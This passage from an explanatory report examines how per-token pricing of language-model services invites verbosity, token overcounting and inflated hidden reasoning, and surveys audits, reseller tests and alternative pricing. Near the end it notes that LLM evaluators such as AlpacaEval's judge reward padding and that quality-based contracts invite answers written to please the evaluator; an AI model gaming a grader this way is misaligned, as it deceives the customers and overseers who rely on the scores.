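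Revenue could also affect length without anyone intending it. Suppose a company has two versions of a model that do equally well in tests of quality, and it releases each to a small group of customers. The wordier version brings in 8% more revenue over the following month. If a manager takes this as a sign that customers find that version more useful, the company will release it to everyone. Repeated over several versions, such choices would make answers longer, yet every employee could truthfully deny having asked for length. OpenAI's commitment not to optimise for revenue would forbid this, but a team might not realise that it was optimising for revenue.

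Only a company's internal records could show whether it makes answers long on purpose. The most useful would be the measures it used to choose between versions of a model, its instructions to raters, and the results of any test in which it released a shorter version to some customers. If the records showed that the company rejected a shorter version that was equally good and made users happier because it sold fewer tokens, they would establish the revenue motive. If they showed that it kept the longer version because users rated it higher, they would be evidence that it only tolerated the length.

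## Miscounted tokens and alternatives to paying per token

A bill for tokens can grow even when answers stay the same length, because the customer usually relies on the provider to count the tokens. It can grow in three ways:

- Extra text: the model writes more.
- Overcounting: the model writes the same text, but the provider counts it as more tokens.
- Invented tokens: the provider bills for tokens that the model never generated.

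Suppose a user asks for the oldest city in the world and the model answers "Damascus". A paragraph about the city's history would be extra text. If the model generated the name as two tokens and the provider billed for four, that would be overcounting. If the provider also billed for 500 reasoning tokens when the model had done no reasoning, those tokens would be invented. Of the three, only the extra text is verbosity and changes what the user reads.

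### One word, several token counts

The Damascus example comes from *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), a study of the incentives that per-token pricing creates. A model's vocabulary contains long tokens and shorter pieces of the same words, down to single characters, so different token sequences can spell the same word. In the paper, the model generates "Dam" and "ascus", but a dishonest provider reports "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The ICML 2026 summary of the paper compares the same four tokens with a single token for the whole word.

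The user receives only the word and can't tell how the model split it. At $20 per million output tokens, two tokens cost $0.00004 and four cost $0.00008. The provider's computing cost is the same either way, so the provider keeps the whole difference, unlike with padding.

Competition can strengthen the incentive to overcount tokens. A provider that halved its listed price and reported twice as many tokens would earn as much per answer as an honest rival, but would look half as expensive to developers comparing price lists.

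Velasco and colleagues show that providers have an incentive to miscount tokens and could profit from doing so. They used open models to simulate a dishonest provider, and don't report that any real provider cheats. Miscounting would normally break a provider's terms of service and risk its reputation. Velasco and colleagues answer that companies have taken such risks before, as when carmakers falsified emissions data, and that small providers have less reputation to lose. These are good reasons to check bills, but they don't show that miscounting is common.

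Honest providers can also charge different amounts for the same text. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to translate, correct or rephrase short texts, and looked for identical outputs with different token counts. An open Qwen model twice produced the same German translation of a sentence, once in 26 tokens and once in 28, which is 7.7% more. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic did this too, though less often than the open models. When it happened in German, the version with the most tokens cost up to 15% more than the one with the fewest.

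An unusual token count therefore doesn't prove that a provider cheated. Chatzi and colleagues propose restricting models to the standard way of splitting each text into tokens, which hardly affected performance or speed in their tests. Users could then count the visible tokens themselves if the tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, is public.

### What disclosure can and cannot prevent

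Providers could also disclose the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. Many providers stop their models from choosing very unlikely tokens. If the reported split of the text into tokens contained one that the model couldn't have chosen, the user would have grounds to dispute the bill. A crude overcount, such as one token per letter, would probably be easy to spot.

Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. But a dishonest provider can overcharge with any plausible split longer than the real one. They tested this with 600 user prompts and a small Llama model, set to choose its words more randomly than usual. When the model could choose from the most likely tokens that together made up 99% of the probability, the provider could overcharge by up to 11.2%. The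 maximum fell to 1.8% at 95% and 0.28% at 90%.

Disclosure therefore makes large overcounts hard to hide, but small ones are still possible. It also works only if the provider is honest. The provider of a closed model could publish false probabilities, or a different tokenizer from the one it uses.

A trusted auditor with access to the model could catch small overcounts by checking many answers. In the method that Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, propose, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write each answer, and subtracts this from the reported number. If the difference for answer i is Eᵢ, the auditor updates a running score M, which starts at 1:

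new M = old M × (1 + λ × Eᵢ)

Here λ is a small constant. For an honest provider, the differences average zero, so the score does not rise on average, and the chance that it ever passes 20 is at most 5%. If a provider added exactly one token to every answer and λ were 0.07, the score would pass 20 after 45 answers.

Real differences vary from answer to answer, but in simulations the audit caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers. The auditor can calculate the probabilities for an open model, but needs legal powers or the provider's cooperation for a closed one.

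### Charging by the character

Velasco and colleagues would rather remove the incentive to cheat than detect cheating. If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens have different prices, the provider earns more by reporting the more expensive one. The price must therefore depend only on the text. Single characters are tokens too, so the price of a longer token must equal the combined price of its characters. They prove that no other kind of pricing removes the incentive if the price of an answer is the sum of the prices of its tokens.

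To switch without changing its average profit margin, a provider can set

price per character = price per token × average number of tokens per character

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token averages four characters, so $20 per million tokens becomes $5 per million characters. The table shows what a customer would pay for three versions of an answer.

| Answer | Charge per token | Charge per character |
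|---|---|---|
| 1,200 characters, correctly counted as 300 tokens | $0.0060 | $0.0060 |
| The same text, overcounted as 360 tokens | $0.0072 | $0.0060 |
| 1,600 characters, correctly counted as 400 tokens | $0.0080 | $0.0080 |

When customers pay per character, overcounting tokens no longer earns the provider anything, and customers can check the number of characters themselves. Padding still raises the bill by a third, whether customers pay per token or per character. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal doesn't stop a provider from making its model more verbose.

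Charging by the character also makes some answers unprofitable, because the cost of generating text depends on the number of tokens. Suppose a provider spends $16 to generate a million tokens and charges $5 per million characters. Text with four characters per token brings in $20 per million tokens, a 20% margin, but text with three brings in only $15, so the provider loses money. In tests with the same Llama model, 92% to 94% of answers stayed profitable, depending on the original margin. The unprofitable ones included many answers to prompts in languages other than English.

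Speakers of those languages would benefit, since they now often pay for more tokens than English speakers do. But providers would have a reason to serve them less well, and could also charge more for the characters those languages use, which the proof allows.

### Auditing hidden reasoning

Reasoning tokens are a separate problem because the provider often hides the reasoning text, so the user can't count them. Charging by the character doesn't help in these cases, because the characters are hidden too. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing language models, points out that a false token count leaves no sign in the answer. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes the simplest form of inflation, in which the provider reports more tokens than the model used.

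A provider could also add random or copied text to the reasoning that the model never generated. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that checks for both false counts and added text. The provider converts each reasoning token and the passage around it into a numerical fingerprint, then combines all the fingerprints into one code for the auditor. Any later change to a token would change the code. The auditor requests a random sample of fingerprints and checks them against the code, which verifies the count without revealing most of the reasoning. Small classifiers then estimate whether the sampled tokens belong in their passages and whether the passages are relevant to the answer.

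CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts in tests, but only 40.1% when a tenth of the tokens were fake. A provider that cheated this little would pass most single audits, though five independent audits would catch it about 92% of the time. CoIn also needs the provider to cooperate by producing the fingerprints, and it can't identify reasoning that is genuine and relevant but longer than necessary.

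An outside auditor could instead estimate how much reasoning a request should need, as *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes. This is probably useful only for finding large or persistent overcharges. The amount of reasoning can vary almost tenfold between attempts at the same question, so a single high count could easily be accurate.

Other proposals rely on proof rather than estimates. *IMMACULATE* uses verifiable computation, in which the provider supplies evidence that it ran the model as claimed, without revealing the model. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026), a survey, also lists trusted hardware, which can certify what program it ran. The survey argues that providers need to build verification into their systems, not just into billing.

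TokenProv, a system from November 2026, covers requests that pass through several companies. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a software agent to draft and check a summary in at most two model calls. The agent might make a third call, or the company passing on the requests might charge for one call twice and leave out the other. With TokenProv, the user first signs a limit on calls, tokens and spending. The companies sign a record each time they pass on a call, and an auditor matches every accepted call to exactly one receipt. Trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof ties the token count to what the model did.

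The version of TokenProv with signed receipts added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request, and the auditor rejected all 1,600 fraudulent test queries. TokenProv works only if the companies involved take part. It proves that a model generated the tokens but doesn't show whether the answer needed them.

### Tests of real services

Two studies from 2026 tested companies that resell access to other developers' models. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts for GPT-4o through ten such companies and compared each charge with the company's published prices. Eight charged the expected amount. One charged 7.6% too much, and another charged 62.8% too much ($11.09 instead of $6.81). Both overcharged for the tokens they reported, so these results aren't evidence that they miscounted tokens.

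A high token count can also make a charge high even when the charge matches the published price. At one of the eight companies that charged correctly, the prompts produced 82% more output tokens than through OpenAI's own service. The difference could come from longer answers, a different model or a different way of counting, and comparing charges with prices can't show which.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, looked for services that secretly make models write more. Their audit sends each of 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with a request for a longer answer. If the service has already lengthened its answers, the request should add little length. The audit flagged seven of 15 services selling OpenAI models.

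Chen and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove deliberate inflation. Their definition also includes any undisclosed change that lengthens answers, even one meant to improve them. Six of the seven flagged services scored exactly the minimum needed for a flag. The audit flagged none of the four services selling the older GPT-4o mini but seven of the 11 selling other models, so some of those models may respond differently to the request. That can't fully explain the flags, because other services advertising the same models passed.

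### Other ways to charge

Providers could also stop linking the price to the amount of text. The table compares four alternatives with charging by the character.

| Method | Growth it discourages | New fault it invites | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per character | Overcounting of visible text | Worse service in some languages | Research proposal |
| Flat subscription | All three, unless the plan limits tokens | Answers that are too short, cheaper models | Claude and ChatGPT plans |
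| Price per task | All three | Disputes over what counts as success | eesel's customer support |
| Payment for quality | All three, if the measure ignores length | Answers written to please the evaluator | Research proposal |
| User-set cap | None below the cap, but it limits the cost of all three | Unfinished answers | OpenAI's token limit for developers |

Under a flat subscription, the provider can save money by shortening answers, cutting reasoning or switching to a cheaper model. Lin and colleagues found signs of switching even where customers paid by the token. At one company, only 13% of the responses sold as GPT-5 matched that model's usual behaviour, compared with 97% of those from OpenAI itself. If a subscription limits tokens instead of messages, the provider again has a reason to overcount them, because subscribers reach the limit sooner and may buy a larger plan.

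A price per completed task makes the seller pay for any waste, but the two sides have to agree on what counts as completed. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant for a refund, receives a link to the refund policy and gives up. The seller may count the case as resolved because the customer stopped writing, while the shop may count it as a failure. A fixed price per support ticket, which eesel charges, is easier to agree on but gives the seller less reason to solve the problem. If the seller buys its model by the token, it still has to watch for padding and miscounted tokens.

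Payment can also depend on how good the answer is. In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) designed contracts to stop providers from secretly using a cheaper model. An automatic evaluator scores each answer, and the score determines the payment. For open-ended conversation, the best contract they found paid nothing for poor answers, a fixed amount for ordinary ones and extra for exceptional ones.

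An invented example shows how the payment changes the provider's choice. Suppose a provider's best model costs 3 cents per programming task and passes the customer's tests 90% of the time, while its cheap model costs 1 cent and passes 60% of the time. If the customer pays t cents only when the code passes, the provider's average profit is

best model: 0.9t − 3

cheap model: 0.6t − 1

The best model is more profitable if t is above about 6.7 cents. The customer then pays at least 6 cents per task on average, twice what the best model costs to run, because they can't see which model the provider uses. Customers often don't know the provider's costs either, so Saig and colleagues designed contracts that work as long as those costs stay below a known limit.

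Under such a contract, the provider gains nothing by miscounting tokens, and extra text only adds to its costs unless it improves the score. Padding the explanation around the code doesn't affect the result of a programming test, but a language model acting as the evaluator may reward it, as the judge in AlpacaEval did. A contract based on such an evaluator could therefore pay for verbosity even without charging per token.

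In *Test-Time Compute Games*, Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to reasoning, and show that providers have an incentive to sell more reasoning even when it hardly improves the answer. They propose an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality, and the user pays according to how much more value the winner offers than the runner-up. Extra reasoning is then profitable for a provider only if it adds enough value, although this depends on how accurately quality is estimated.

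A user-set cap is the easiest protection to adopt because it works with per-token pricing. At $20 per million output tokens, a cap of 1,000 tokens limits the output charge to 2 cents. If an answer needed only 300 tokens, the customer could lose at most 1.4 cents to padding or miscounting. As Chen and colleagues point out, a cap limits the charge but doesn't show whether the provider inflated it. A cap can also cut off an answer that has no padding, and if it includes reasoning tokens, the model may use up the whole allowance on a hard problem before writing any answer.
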